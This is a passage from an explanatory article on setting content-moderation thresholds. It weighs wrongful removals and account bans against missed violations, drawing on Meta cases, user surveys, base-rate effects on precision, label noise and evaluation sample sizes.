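Uncertainty about severity matters much more in some rows than in others. Halving or doubling s moves the hate speech threshold to 0.67 or 0.33, a range that covers many of the posts people argue about. The same changes move the threshold for child sexual abuse material only to 0.02 or 0.005, so a platform can be very unsure how to weigh such material and still know that it should hide a doubtful image at once.

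Five categories are also fewer than most policies need. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Lew and colleagues, 2022) uses detectors for narrower features, such as weapons, rude gestures or the presence of a minor. It searches for the combination of thresholds that best fits a given policy, so a platform can change its policy without retraining the detectors.

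### When the action is as grave as the harm

With the same mild action in every row, the table seems to support the common advice that graver harms deserve lower thresholds. But graver harms can also bring harsher actions. The Oversight Board explains that Meta can disable a whole account after a single violation involving child sexual exploitation. Meta also warns users that it reports such cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child abuse in the United States.

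The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* shows how these actions affect people who have done nothing wrong. More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about bans from Instagram and Facebook, many of them over child exploitation. A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his account in May and feared the police would come to his door. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then reviewed the case and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account at the end of July with an apology, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him. A 21-year-old in Texas who hopes to work in juvenile justice got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

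Meta denied having a problem on Facebook or Instagram beyond an error that affected Facebook Groups. In July 2025 it said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If 99% of those removals were right, 6,350 were wrong. The true error rate could be higher or lower, and it can't be determined from complaints to a broadcaster.

The complaints continued into 2026. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes a Baltimore County family whose daughter lost an account devoted to her dogs, until a television station intervened and Meta told the family, "We got this wrong." In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users often could appeal only to more AI. The same month, Meta disabled the account of a 19-year-old sports photographer who found most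 of his clients through Instagram. According to PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026), Meta rejected his appeal and admitted the mistake only after a local news station reached a human representative.

Cases like these raise T and add a fixed amount of harm from the accusation. Suppose that hiding a suspect image already prevents the 200 units of harm in the table, and that disabling the account would prevent another 100 by stopping future posts. Suppose also that an innocent user suffers 20 units of harm for each day without the account, waits 30 days on average to get it back, and suffers 300 units from the accusation itself. Wrongly disabling the account then adds 20 × 30 + 300 = 900 units of harm, so the threshold for disabling is 900/(900 + 100), or 0.9, while the threshold for hiding the image is still 0.01. If the probability of a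 violation is 0.3, the agent should hide the image immediately and leave the account open while someone investigates.

If the agent can only disable the account or do nothing, disabling gets credit for all 300 units of prevented harm, and its threshold drops to 0.75. At a probability of 0.8, the agent would then disable the account even though hiding the image would do more good overall. Designers should therefore set a weight for each pair of harm and action, and compare each action with the next milder one.

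The Oversight Board reached a similar view from human rights principles. It agreed that Meta was right to disable the account that threatened the journalist, but objected that Meta had no option between permanent disablement and the ordinary system of strikes. It suggested that a long but temporary suspension may be more proportionate where there are mitigating factors. Meta can already impose such suspensions on Facebook accounts, but not on Instagram accounts. Douek likewise argues that removing a whole account calls for much stronger procedural protection than attaching a link to a post.

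A false report to the authorities also harms the people the policy is meant to protect, because investigators who spend time on it have less time for real abuse. CBS News reports that in New Mexico's lawsuit accusing Meta of failing to protect children, an investigator testified that Meta's AI was flooding investigators with false claims. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, another witness said that about two-thirds of the country's Internet Crimes Against Children units had at one time declined Meta's tips because they were poor quality, though reports had since improved. Meta's head of child safety policy attributed the over-reporting to federal reporting law, as Hughes and Dinzeo describe in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (2026). If the law is the reason, Meta can't fix the problem just by raising its agent's reporting threshold. Whatever the reason,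 c_O for a report should include the investigators' lost time.

Meta also faces accusations of the opposite error in the same category. Kanchwala's *No System Perfect, Our Review Process May Not Detect All Policy Violations* covers a BBC test in India that found paid Instagram ads linked to child sexual abuse material. Meta removed the flagged content but called the BBC's characterisation "categorically inaccurate". India's IT ministry ordered Instagram to disable all such ads, according to ANI's *Meta Removes Child Abuse Ads After Government Notice* (2026). Meta could be both too quick to disable accounts and too slow to block ads, since these are separate decisions and mistakes in each cause different harms.

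### Reading a price back from practice

A platform that has never published its weights may still reveal them through its thresholds. Rearranging the threshold formula gives

c_O / c_U = t / (1 − t).

A Reuters investigation found that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. At a threshold of t = 0.95, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Taken at face value, Meta treated wrongly banning one honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as failing to ban one fraudulent advertiser.

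This reading assumes that the score is calibrated and that nothing else limits the decision. Calibration matters a great deal near the top of the scale, where a true 90% gives a ratio of 9 and a true 99% gives 99. If only 80% of the advertisers at Meta's cut-off were frauds, the ratio would be 4.

The second assumption is false. Meta charged likely scammers below the cut-off higher prices for their ads, a measure called "penalty bids" in the documents, so the 95% threshold separates bans from penalties. Suppose a ban prevents 10 units of harm from a fraudulent advertiser and a penalty prevents 6, while a ban does 80 units of harm to an honest advertiser and a penalty does 4. Choosing the ban over the penalty prevents 4 more units of harm if the advertiser is fraudulent and causes 76 more if it is honest, which gives the ratio of 19. Compared with doing nothing, though, the wrongful ban does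 only 8 times as much harm as the missed fraud.

Meta's concern for its own revenue could produce the same threshold. In the first half of 2025, according to one document, the team vetting advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. This limit covered revenue lost by blocking scam ads as well as by blocking honest ads by mistake. Suppose Meta judges that a wrongful ban and a missed fraud each do one unit of harm to other people, and counts the revenue lost through any ban as 0.9 units. Then c_O is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and c_U is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the ratio is again 19, even though Meta considers the two errors equally harmful to others.

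Other rules restricted bans further. According to one document, a small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it. Others show that some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being banned. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents "present a selective view" and that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that the higher prices had reduced scam reports and, slightly, ad revenue. He later said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year (Carrier Management, 2025).

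The ratio of 19 is thus weak evidence of how much Meta cares about honest advertisers compared with scam victims. It is still useful, because a platform that rejects the ratio has to explain which other constraint led it to wait for 95% certainty.

### Asking people for the weights

A more direct method is to ask users how bad each error is. For *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) recruited 136 regular social media users, after a pilot with 24. Each participant judged an invented platform's decisions on 40 tweets, half of them hateful. The decisions fell into five groups of eight: hateful posts the platform had caught, hateful posts it had missed, harmless posts it had left alone, harmless posts it had classed as hateful, and posts it had left to a human moderator.

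Half of the participants used magnitude estimation, a method from psychophysics in which people choose their own numbers. Someone who disagrees twice as strongly with one decision as with another should give it a number twice as large. The participants practised by estimating the lengths of lines. The other half used a 100-point scale. The researchers rescaled each participant's magnitude estimates so that they fell between −100 and 100, took the median for each tweet, and averaged the medians within each group:

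| Decision | Magnitude estimation | 100-point scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hate caught | 18.15 | 77.00 |
| Harmless post left alone | 36.32 | 86.31 |
| Harmless post classed as hateful | −16.69 | −51.00 |
| Hate missed | −28.08 | −62.43 |
| Left to a moderator | −4.82 | −16.37 |

On the first scale, c_O is 36.32 + 16.69 = 53.01 and c_U is 18.15 + 28.08 = 46.23, so the threshold is 0.53. Lammerts and colleagues also considered the view that users simply expect correct decisions, which sets the value of both correct outcomes to zero and lowers the threshold to 0.37. On the 100-point scale, the two thresholds are 0.50 and 0.45. The same answers can therefore lead to removing a post that is probably harmless or leaving up one that is probably hateful, depending on whether the designer gives credit for correct decisions.

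According to the paper's discussion, users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished, much like the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But when participants rated the errors themselves, they rated missed hate as worse than wrongful moderation on both scales. On the first scale, c_O is higher than c_U because participants gave a high value to leaving harmless posts alone.

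That value is also one of the least reliable in the study. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, participants using magnitude estimation scored 0.92 for missed hate and 0.39 for wrongful moderation, but only 0.07 for caught hate and 0.10 for harmless posts left alone. This may be partly because they disagreed about which posts were hateful. Anyone who thinks a "hateful" tweet is harmless will see little value in catching it, which lowers the estimate of c_U.

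The value given to correct decisions also determines whether human review looks worthwhile. With all five ratings counted, two of the three classifiers tested did best by never referring a post to a moderator, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. With correct decisions valued at zero, the best policy on familiar data referred between 20% and 32% of posts. Counting all five ratings seems unfair to human review, because it credits correct automatic decisions but not the correct decisions that moderators may later reach on referred posts.

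A larger survey of this kind would still leave gaps. The participants were bystanders, and people targeted by the hate or people whose posts were removed might have given different numbers. The survey also asked about classifications of single tweets, so its weights don't carry over to account bans. A platform could ask both groups the same questions and describe the actual penalty, including how long a wrongly banned user waits to get the account back.

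### Who wants which balance

People who want platforms to remove less usually worry about different victims than people who want them to remove more. Free-expression groups think first of the speaker and the audience, but many of their demands concern how platforms correct mistakes. SMEX, a digital-rights group, responded to the Oversight Board's ruling on account bans by stressing its call for clear rules, due process and fair appeals. These reforms would mostly reduce T, the time to restoration, without requiring platforms to leave more violations up.

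Safety and victims' groups focus on the people whom violating content reaches. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case said the harassment forced her to take security measures that restricted her work and private life. Meta acted on the threats only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board criticised both the delay and the weak safeguards for banned users in the same ruling, so the two camps' aims don't always conflict.

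Some governments press platforms to remove more content, and others press them to remove less. New Mexico and India accused Meta of removing too little child abuse material, while the US Federal Trade Commission asked the public in 2025 for examples of "technology platform censorship". According to Tech Policy Press, Democrats in the United States often seek laws that would make platforms take down more, and Republicans seek laws that would make them leave more up.

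Regulators can change a platform's own costs through fines, but only if the fines are large enough. The documents Reuters obtained show that Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads, while the riskiest of those ads brought in about $7 billion a year. A fine of that size adds little to the company's own cost of leaving the ads up.

Since no set of weights will satisfy everyone, Douek argues that platforms should choose openly which errors to prefer. She contrasts this with traditional American free-speech law, which judges each restriction individually and tries hard to avoid punishing protected speech. She thinks this approach fails when a platform makes millions of decisions a day and is certain to get many wrong. She therefore wants platforms to state the purpose of each rule, explain which interests they weighed, and publish and defend their error rates.

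Her main evidence that candour can work comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Facebook, Twitter and YouTube sent their moderators home, relied more on automated tools and announced that they would make more mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that usually criticises automated moderation, credited them for their frankness and focused on making sure the measures were temporary. But an emergency is a favourable test because people expect it to end. They might be less forgiving if a platform announced that it would wrongly disable some number of accounts every year indefinitely.

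One objection is that a well-chosen error rate does not help a person wrongly accused of child exploitation. Douek replies that no legal system guarantees a correct decision, and that accepting errors creates a duty to provide a reliable way to challenge them. She suggests that people might tolerate wrongful removals more readily if they could count on a quick reversal without help from the press. The photographer who needed a television station's help to recover his account could not count on that. She also concedes that transparency takes resources and can reduce trust. Publishing detailed thresholds could help people evade detection, but a platform can explain how it weighs wrongful bans against missed abuse without publishing its detector's scores.

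### Errors concentrated on one group

A weight for each category controls the total number of errors, but not who suffers them. Suppose an agent enforcing a hate speech rule sees 10,000 harmless posts, 1,000 of them in a minority dialect. It wrongly removes 50 of the dialect posts and 45 of the other 9,000. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.95%, within a 1% cap, but the rate is 5% for speakers of the dialect and 0.5% for everyone else.

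Some evidence suggests that real systems have this pattern. Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?*, reviewed eight years of research for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, and concluded that unjustified moderation falls overwhelmingly on people of colour, LGBTQ+ people, religious minorities and women. Possible causes include the wording of policies, biased training data, and systems that miss cultural context. The review also found little evidence that platforms penalised conservatives disproportionately, because differences in removals largely matched differences in rule-breaking. A fair comparison between groups therefore has to look only at harmless posts, as the false-positive rate does.

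The affected group may be people who post about the same subject rather than people who share a dialect. The Fuller Project reports complaints from people who post about sexual and reproductive health. One of them, the creator of The Vulva Gallery, lost nine years of work and her main source of income when Instagram removed the gallery.

Averages can hide such errors even from the platform. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company estimates wrongful removals by measuring precision separately for narrower parts of the platform, such as each type of harm, and multiplying the share of mistakes by the number of removals. Where it has too few samples, it uses the precision of the next broader level. Suppose a platform did this for a dialect with 2,000 removals, and precision was 60% in the dialect but 90% in the whole category. It would estimate 200 wrongful removals in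 the dialect when there were actually 800. Checking 50 of the 2,000 removals would help only somewhat, since finding 80% of them correct would be consistent with a true precision anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

Whether the reward needs to change depends on the cause. If the agent's scores run too high for one dialect, so that only 30% of the posts it scores 0.6 are violating, the penalties may be fine and the scores need recalibrating for that dialect. If the agent simply makes more mistakes on that dialect, designers can set a separate cap on its false-positive rate there and raise the penalty for wrongful removals of those posts until the agent meets the cap. Wilson and colleagues did something similar for people who used Instagram through a mobile browser. Labellers can record the dialect of each training post, so the deployed agent doesn't have to guess it.

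A higher penalty for wrongly removing posts in a dialect also makes the agent less likely to remove violating posts in that dialect, and the targets of those posts may belong to the same community. Designers therefore need to track both recall and the false-positive rate for that group.

None of these adjustments helps if the labels are biased. If annotators mistake a friendly in-group expression for a slur, raising c_O doesn't protect the post, because c_O applies only to posts labelled harmless. The platform needs labels from people who know the dialect before any weight on wrongful removals can protect the people who speak it.

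## Why accuracy on a balanced test set misleads when violations are rare

A developer who has decided how to weigh wrongful removals against missed violations still has to check that the agent's decisions reflect that weighting, usually on a labelled test set. A random sample of posts contains few violations, so developers often build balanced sets, half violating and half harmless, or score the agent by balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless posts left up. Both methods measure how the agent treats each kind of post, but not how many mistakes it will make on a platform where harmless posts outnumber violating ones by hundreds to one.

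### Two agents and a million posts

Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Out of N posts, the agent correctly removes N·π·R and wrongly removes N·(1 − π)·F, so

precision = π·R / (π·R + (1 − π)·F).

R and F each describe one class of post, so they stay the same when only the mix of classes changes, but precision changes with the mix. For example, a million posts might include 1,000 violations, a base rate of 0.1%. That order of magnitude is realistic, since Meta estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity drew 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026.

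| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.01% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Correct removals | 950 | 700 |
| Missed violations | 50 | 300 |
| Wrongful removals | 49,950 | 100 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 87.5% |

Agent A scores ten points higher than agent B on balanced accuracy, but 98% of its removals are mistakes. It catches 250 more violations than B and wrongly removes 49,850 more posts, so it is the better agent only if one missed violation is worse than about 199 wrongful removals (49,850 / 250). The highest ratio in the invented weights for five harms is 100, for an image of child sexual abuse, so B would be the better choice for all five.

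A and B could be the same model with a low and a high removal threshold. A developer who tuned the threshold for balanced accuracy would then pick the low one.

On a balanced test set, A looks better if a miss is at least a fifth as bad as a wrongful removal. The platform has 999 harmless posts for every violating one, so this break-even ratio rises from 0.2 to 199 there. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) derives this scaling for models that detect power-line defects in drone images. Defects made up 37.9% of its benchmark, but reported rates on real lines are 10 to 100 times lower. A break-even ratio measured on that benchmark would be about 60 times as high on a line with a 1% defect rate.

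### Detectors re-scored at realistic rates

Detector rankings can reverse when researchers recalculate performance for the low violation rates of real systems. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) re-scored detectors of AI-generated images for a stream in which 1% of images are synthetic. One detector had a precision of 57%, while an ensemble of several detectors had 13%, because its false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high. The paper's own benchmark results had seemed to favor the ensemble.

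*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, its precision is 47.6%. If only 0.1% are attacks, the defence needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% to achieve nearly the same precision (47.4%). So when violations are ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must be about ten times lower to keep precision similar.

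Both of these calculations assume that error rates carry over from the test to the platform, but they often don't. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with real posts. Its dataset contains 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The study compared public hate speech detectors by average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. The detectors scored 87.2% on test cases built around known difficulties, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

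Rarity accounts for some of that fall. Ranking tweets at random would give an average precision of about 0.7%, so 9.4% is still much better than chance. But the harmless tweets were also harder to tell apart from hateful ones than a typical test set would suggest. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, and they made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample. This problem would not show up in results from a test set whose harmless half is mostly everyday chat, even after adjusting those results for the class mix.

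The detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and some are language models with only eight billion parameters, so 9.4% is a poor guide to how today's agents perform. The differences between the three tests are more likely to hold for newer agents. One that scores 95% on a curated set could still do much worse on a random day's posts.

### What a balanced test assumes about costs

Let M be the number of missed violations and W the number of wrongful removals among the million posts. Then

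balanced accuracy = 1 − ½ · (M / 1,000 + W / 999,000).

When one post in 1,000 is a violation, one more miss lowers accuracy on a balanced test set as much as 999 more wrongful removals. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximizing accuracy on a rebalanced test set minimizes total cost only when the true cost ratio matches the class ratio, here 999 to 1. The class ratio is a poor way to weigh the two errors, because if a platform halved its spam, each missed spam post would count about twice as heavily as before.

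Ordinary accuracy misleads when one kind of error is worse than the other, and rarity alone doesn't make it misleading. It has a bad reputation for rare events because an agent that never removes anything can score well, as it does here with 99.9%. Agent B scores 99.96% and agent A 95%. If the two errors are equally bad, doing nothing is better than using agent A, since it makes 1,000 mistakes instead of 50,000. Lombardo and colleagues make the same point about corrections for imbalance in general, which can do harm when errors on the common class are the worse ones.

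### Correcting a score for a different mix

Training on a balanced set builds the same assumption into the agent's decisions. The effect is easiest to see in odds, where a probability p becomes p / (1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds that a post is violating are the odds before anyone reads it, multiplied by how much more often such a post occurs among violating posts than among harmless ones. Only the starting odds depend on the class mix. If π₀ is the share of violating posts in the training set and π the share on the platform, then

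odds on the platform = odds in training × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

For a half-and-half training set, the starting odds are 1. At a base rate of 0.1% they are 1/999, so the agent's odds have to be divided by 999. The table converts a score that is calibrated on a balanced set into the actual probability of a violation:

| Score on balanced set | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
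|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

An agent trained on a balanced set with equal penalties for both errors removes any post that scores above 0.5. If only 0.1% of posts break the rule, a post at that cut-off has one chance in a thousand of breaking it, so the agent acts as if a miss were 999 times as bad as a wrongful removal. To treat the two errors as equally bad, it should remove only posts that score above 0.999. Even if a miss is four times as bad, the cut-off should be about 0.996.

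Elkan proves a theorem that applies this relationship. It shows how a developer can change the proportion of harmless examples in the training set to get the decisions that given penalties for the two kinds of error call for. But he then argues that changing this proportion has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. The formula describes an agent whose scores match its training mix, so a developer should check on real posts whether a particular agent's scores do this before applying the formula's division by 999.

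The correction also needs scores that distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, which rules out the all-or-nothing scores of many models that reason before answering. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model (one that screens the output of other AI systems) that gives a label without written reasoning and has calibrated scores. When it referred the least confident half of its cases elsewhere, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

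### Which base rate applies

Platforms publish prevalence as a share of views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates it, dividing a day's views of violating items by that day's views of all items. A reward that scores each verdict once counts items instead of views, and the share of items that violate policy can differ greatly from the share of views they receive.

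Suppose the 999,000 harmless posts get 100 views each. If the 1,000 violating posts get 20 views each, perhaps because the platform takes many down early, prevalence is 0.02%. If they spread widely and get 300 views each, it is 0.3%. The base rate by item is 0.1% in both cases. Prevalence also leaves out posts the platform removed before anyone saw them, although the agent had to judge those too. A developer who plugs published prevalence into the precision formula could therefore overestimate or underestimate precision.

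The right base rate is the share of violating items among those that reach the agent for a decision. User reports and earlier filters can raise that share a lot. Suppose an earlier filter passes on 90% of violating posts and 2% of harmless ones. The agent then receives 900 violating posts and 19,980 harmless ones, a base rate of 4.3%. If agent A kept its error rates on this stream, its precision would rise from 1.9% to 46%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* similarly recommends checking only the interactions where a decision matters most.

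Agent A probably wouldn't keep its error rates, though. The harmless posts that a filter passes on to it are the ones that resemble violations. The agent will wrongly remove a larger share of these, so its false-positive rate has to be measured again on the filtered stream. The base rate will also be uncertain, and will change with the news and with spam campaigns. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* therefore advises reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. Agent B's precision is 87.5% at a base rate of 0.1%, but 41% at 0.01%.

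Violation rates also vary enough between places to matter. Tonneau and colleagues found that 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.2% of the Kenyan ones. An agent with the same recall and false-positive rate in both countries would make far more wrongful removals for each correct one in Kenya than in India.

### When wrong labels outnumber violations

Suppose the labels are no longer all correct, and reviewers recognize every violation but wrongly label 1% of harmless posts as violating. Among the million posts, they produce 9,990 false labels and 1,000 true ones. Agent B, which catches 70% of violations, would appear to catch about 6%, because it correctly leaves up nearly all of the mislabelled posts.

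The damage to training depends on which posts reviewers mislabel. If the mistakes are random, every harmless post has a 1% chance of being labeled "violating", and an agent that learns these labels well will never give a post less than a 1% probability of being a violation. This hardly matters with a removal threshold of 0.2 or 0.5, but with a threshold below 0.01 the agent would remove everything. A very low threshold is therefore safe only if the labels' error rate is even lower. If reviewers instead mislabel most posts of one recognizable kind, such as satire, the agent learns to repeat their mistakes even when wrongful removals and missed violations are penalized equally.

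Pinterest ran into the problem when it began using language models to label its daily samples. If the labeller recognizes a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless content, the measured rate is

measured = r·π + f·(1 − π).

Dobi and colleagues point out that when the true violation rate is 0.1%, even a false positive rate (f) of 0.1% makes about half of all measured violations false. Missed violations distort the measured rate much less, since a recall (r) of 90% lowers it by at most a tenth. They therefore write their prompts to keep f as low as possible while holding r above a minimum.

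When r and f are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate, (measured − f) / (r − f), a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. When violations are rare, a small error in f can change the result greatly. With a true rate of 0.1%, an r of 90% and an f of 1%, the measured rate is 1.089%, and the correction recovers 0.1%. If a validation study puts f at 0.9% instead, the result more than doubles to 0.21%. If it puts f at 1.1%, the result is negative. Estimating f precisely takes many correctly labelled harmless items, which is why Dobi and colleagues based the size of their validation samples on the harmless items.

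A remedy that takes less work is to have a second reviewer check every "violating" label. In the example, this adds 10,990 reviews, about 1% of the original work. If the second reviewer also errs on 1% of harmless posts, independently of the first, only about 100 of the 9,990 false labels remain. Real reviewers are unlikely to be that independent. At Pinterest, experts found that the labeller's false positives were rarely innocuous and were typically close to the policy line, where a second reviewer may well make the same mistake. Taking the majority of three human reviews instead of one improved F1 by about three percentage points, which is useful but far from a hundredfold reduction in errors.

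Past enforcement decisions provide labels without new annotation, but they include both wrongful enforcement and missed violations. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares decisions by Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels, with human judgments. Annotators considered several moderated posts safe and flagged some similar posts that Bluesky had left alone.

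### Separate samples for precision and recall

Precision is measured on the posts an agent removed and recall on all violating posts, so each needs its own sample. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 posts that Bluesky's service had labelled and 1,000 random posts from the whole stream. Two of the researchers judged each post safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the labelled posts. They found 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, and the service had labelled six of them, a recall of 22%.

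The precision figure must be reweighted to reflect the platform. The researchers sampled equal numbers of posts from nine categories to cover the rare ones, but about 70% of the real labels in those categories were for pornography, where precision was 100%. The "rude" label, with 51% precision, accounted for only about 2%. Weighting each category by its actual number of labels raises overall precision to about 95%. Precision for "rude" may also be higher than 51%, since almost all of those posts were replies and the annotators saw them without the conversation.

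The recall figure is much less certain. With only 27 unsafe posts, the 95% range runs from roughly 10% to 40%. Label errors could also change the figure. If the annotators had wrongly flagged ten of the harmless posts (about 1%), the service would have caught six of 17 violations, or 35%. Recall is still most likely low, and the study helps explain why. The service's automated rules act only on very high scores, such as 0.96 for self-harm images. Singh and colleagues examined 36 unsafe images that the service had missed, and 22 of them had scored fairly high on a relevant feature but below the cut-off. Like agent B, Bluesky's automation applies few wrongful labels and misses many violations.

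Reweighting works for balanced test sets too. In a set of 500 violating and 500 harmless posts, each violating post stands for two on the platform and each harmless post for 1,998. Lombardo and colleagues give general formulas that combine such weights with the costs of errors. Reweighting corrects the proportions, but it can't make up for having too few harmless posts. If agent B removes none of the 500 harmless posts, its estimated precision is 100%. If it removes one, that counts as 1,998 wrongful removals and the estimate falls to 26%.

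### Measures that keep the costs in view

A common alternative to balanced accuracy is recall at a fixed precision, which Meta's training study reports at 90% precision. Peng, Travadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification*, frame this as maximizing recall while keeping precision above a chosen level. They recommend this approach over balanced accuracy when one class matters more than the other, or when a measure has to reach a set level.

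Precision has to be calculated at the real class mix. On a balanced set, agent A has a precision of 95% and meets a 90% target. At a base rate of 0.1%, an agent with 70% recall meets that target only if its false-positive rate is below 0.008%, and even agent B narrowly fails.

Because precision is an average over all removals, a precision target also permits doubtful removals if enough clear ones offset them. In the invented stream of 10,000 posts, removing the groups that scored 0.9 and 0.6 gives a precision of exactly 80%. An agent with an 80% target may therefore remove posts that are only 60% likely to break the rule, even if weighing wrongful removals against missed violations would favor leaving them up.

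Expected cost avoids this problem by weighting each error by how bad it is. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the expected cost per million posts is 4 × 50 + 49,950 = 50,150 units for agent A and 4 × 300 + 100 = 1,300 for agent B. Removing nothing has an expected cost of 4,000, so the platform would be better off without agent A.

Medical researchers use a closely related measure called net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced to judge diagnostic tests by their consequences. It counts the true cases found and subtracts the false alarms at an exchange rate set by the threshold t:

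net benefit = R·π − F·(1 − π)·t / (1 − t).

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate the exchange rate with a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For moderation, the rate is the cost ratio c_O / c_U. The table gives net benefit per million posts, in violations caught:

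| Cost of a miss, in wrongful removals | Remove nothing | Agent A | Agent B | Remove everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | −49,000 | 600 | −998,000 |
| 4 | 0 | −11,538 | 675 | −248,750 |
| 99 | 0 | 445 | 699 | −9,091 |
| 199 | 0 | 699 | 699 | −4,020 |
| 999 | 0 | 900 | 700 | 0 |

At a ratio of 4, agent B is worth as much as an agent that catches 675 violations and never removes a harmless post. The method includes columns for removing nothing and removing everything because an agent that does worse than both is not worth running. The table also helps when people can't agree on the ratio. Anyone who sets it below 199 should choose B, so committee members who favor 4 and those who favor 99 would make the same choice.

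Unlike measures based only on ranking, net benefit also penalizes badly calibrated scores. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so the area under the ROC curve (a standard measure of ranking) doesn't change, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and turns down a biopsy he needs. An agent trained on a balanced set instead overestimates risk, so it can rank posts well and still remove far too many. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces through earlier research how precision depends on the base rate while summaries of the ROC curve do not.

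All of these measures give every miss in a category the same weight. Lombardo and colleagues tested this simplification on simulated decisions about customers who might leave a company. An average cost per error ranked the outcomes well in most cases, but it became unreliable when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than 60% of revenue. Views on social media can be similarly concentrated. When a few posts reach most of the audience, an evaluation should weight each miss by the views that removal would have prevented.

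### How many posts a test needs

An agent that looks for rare violations needs a very low false-positive rate, and confirming that rate requires many harmless test posts. Suppose the platform wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. If the true rate were exactly 0.01%, the chance of seeing no wrongful removals in n harmless posts would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. In general, zero errors in n harmless posts puts the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

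One error raises the requirement to about 47,000 posts, and two raise it to 63,000. An agent with a true error rate of 0.005%, half the limit, still has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 posts without an error, so a platform should plan for a larger sample. In the Bluesky study, the service had labelled none of the 973 harmless posts in the random sample. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that its false-positive rate was below about 0.3%. At a recall of 22%, a third of its labels could still have been wrong. The separate sample of labelled posts ruled this out.

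Choosing between two agents takes less evidence than proving that one of them meets a limit. Vickers and colleagues argue that a person choosing between options should take the one with the higher expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. A few hundred harmless posts can show that agent A wrongly removes about one in 20, which rules it out under most weightings of wrongful removals against missed violations. A platform that has promised its users a false-positive rate below 0.01% needs the 30,000 harmless posts to show that an agent meets that limit.

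Measuring recall requires a sample with enough violating posts, which are hard to find when violations are rare. Estimating a recall of 70% to within five percentage points takes about 320 of them, and at a base rate of 0.1% a plain random sample would have to contain 320,000 posts. Pinterest reduces the labeling needed by sampling items in proportion to their views and to a risk score from its existing models, then weighting the results back to the full population. For a fixed number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples drawn by views alone. Every item keeps some chance of selection, because a sample limited to high scores would miss the violations that the existing models overlook. Relying too heavily on the score can also make the estimate less precise. In one of the team's simulations, raising the score to the fourth power made the uncertainty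 range 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

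## What training does to the chosen weights

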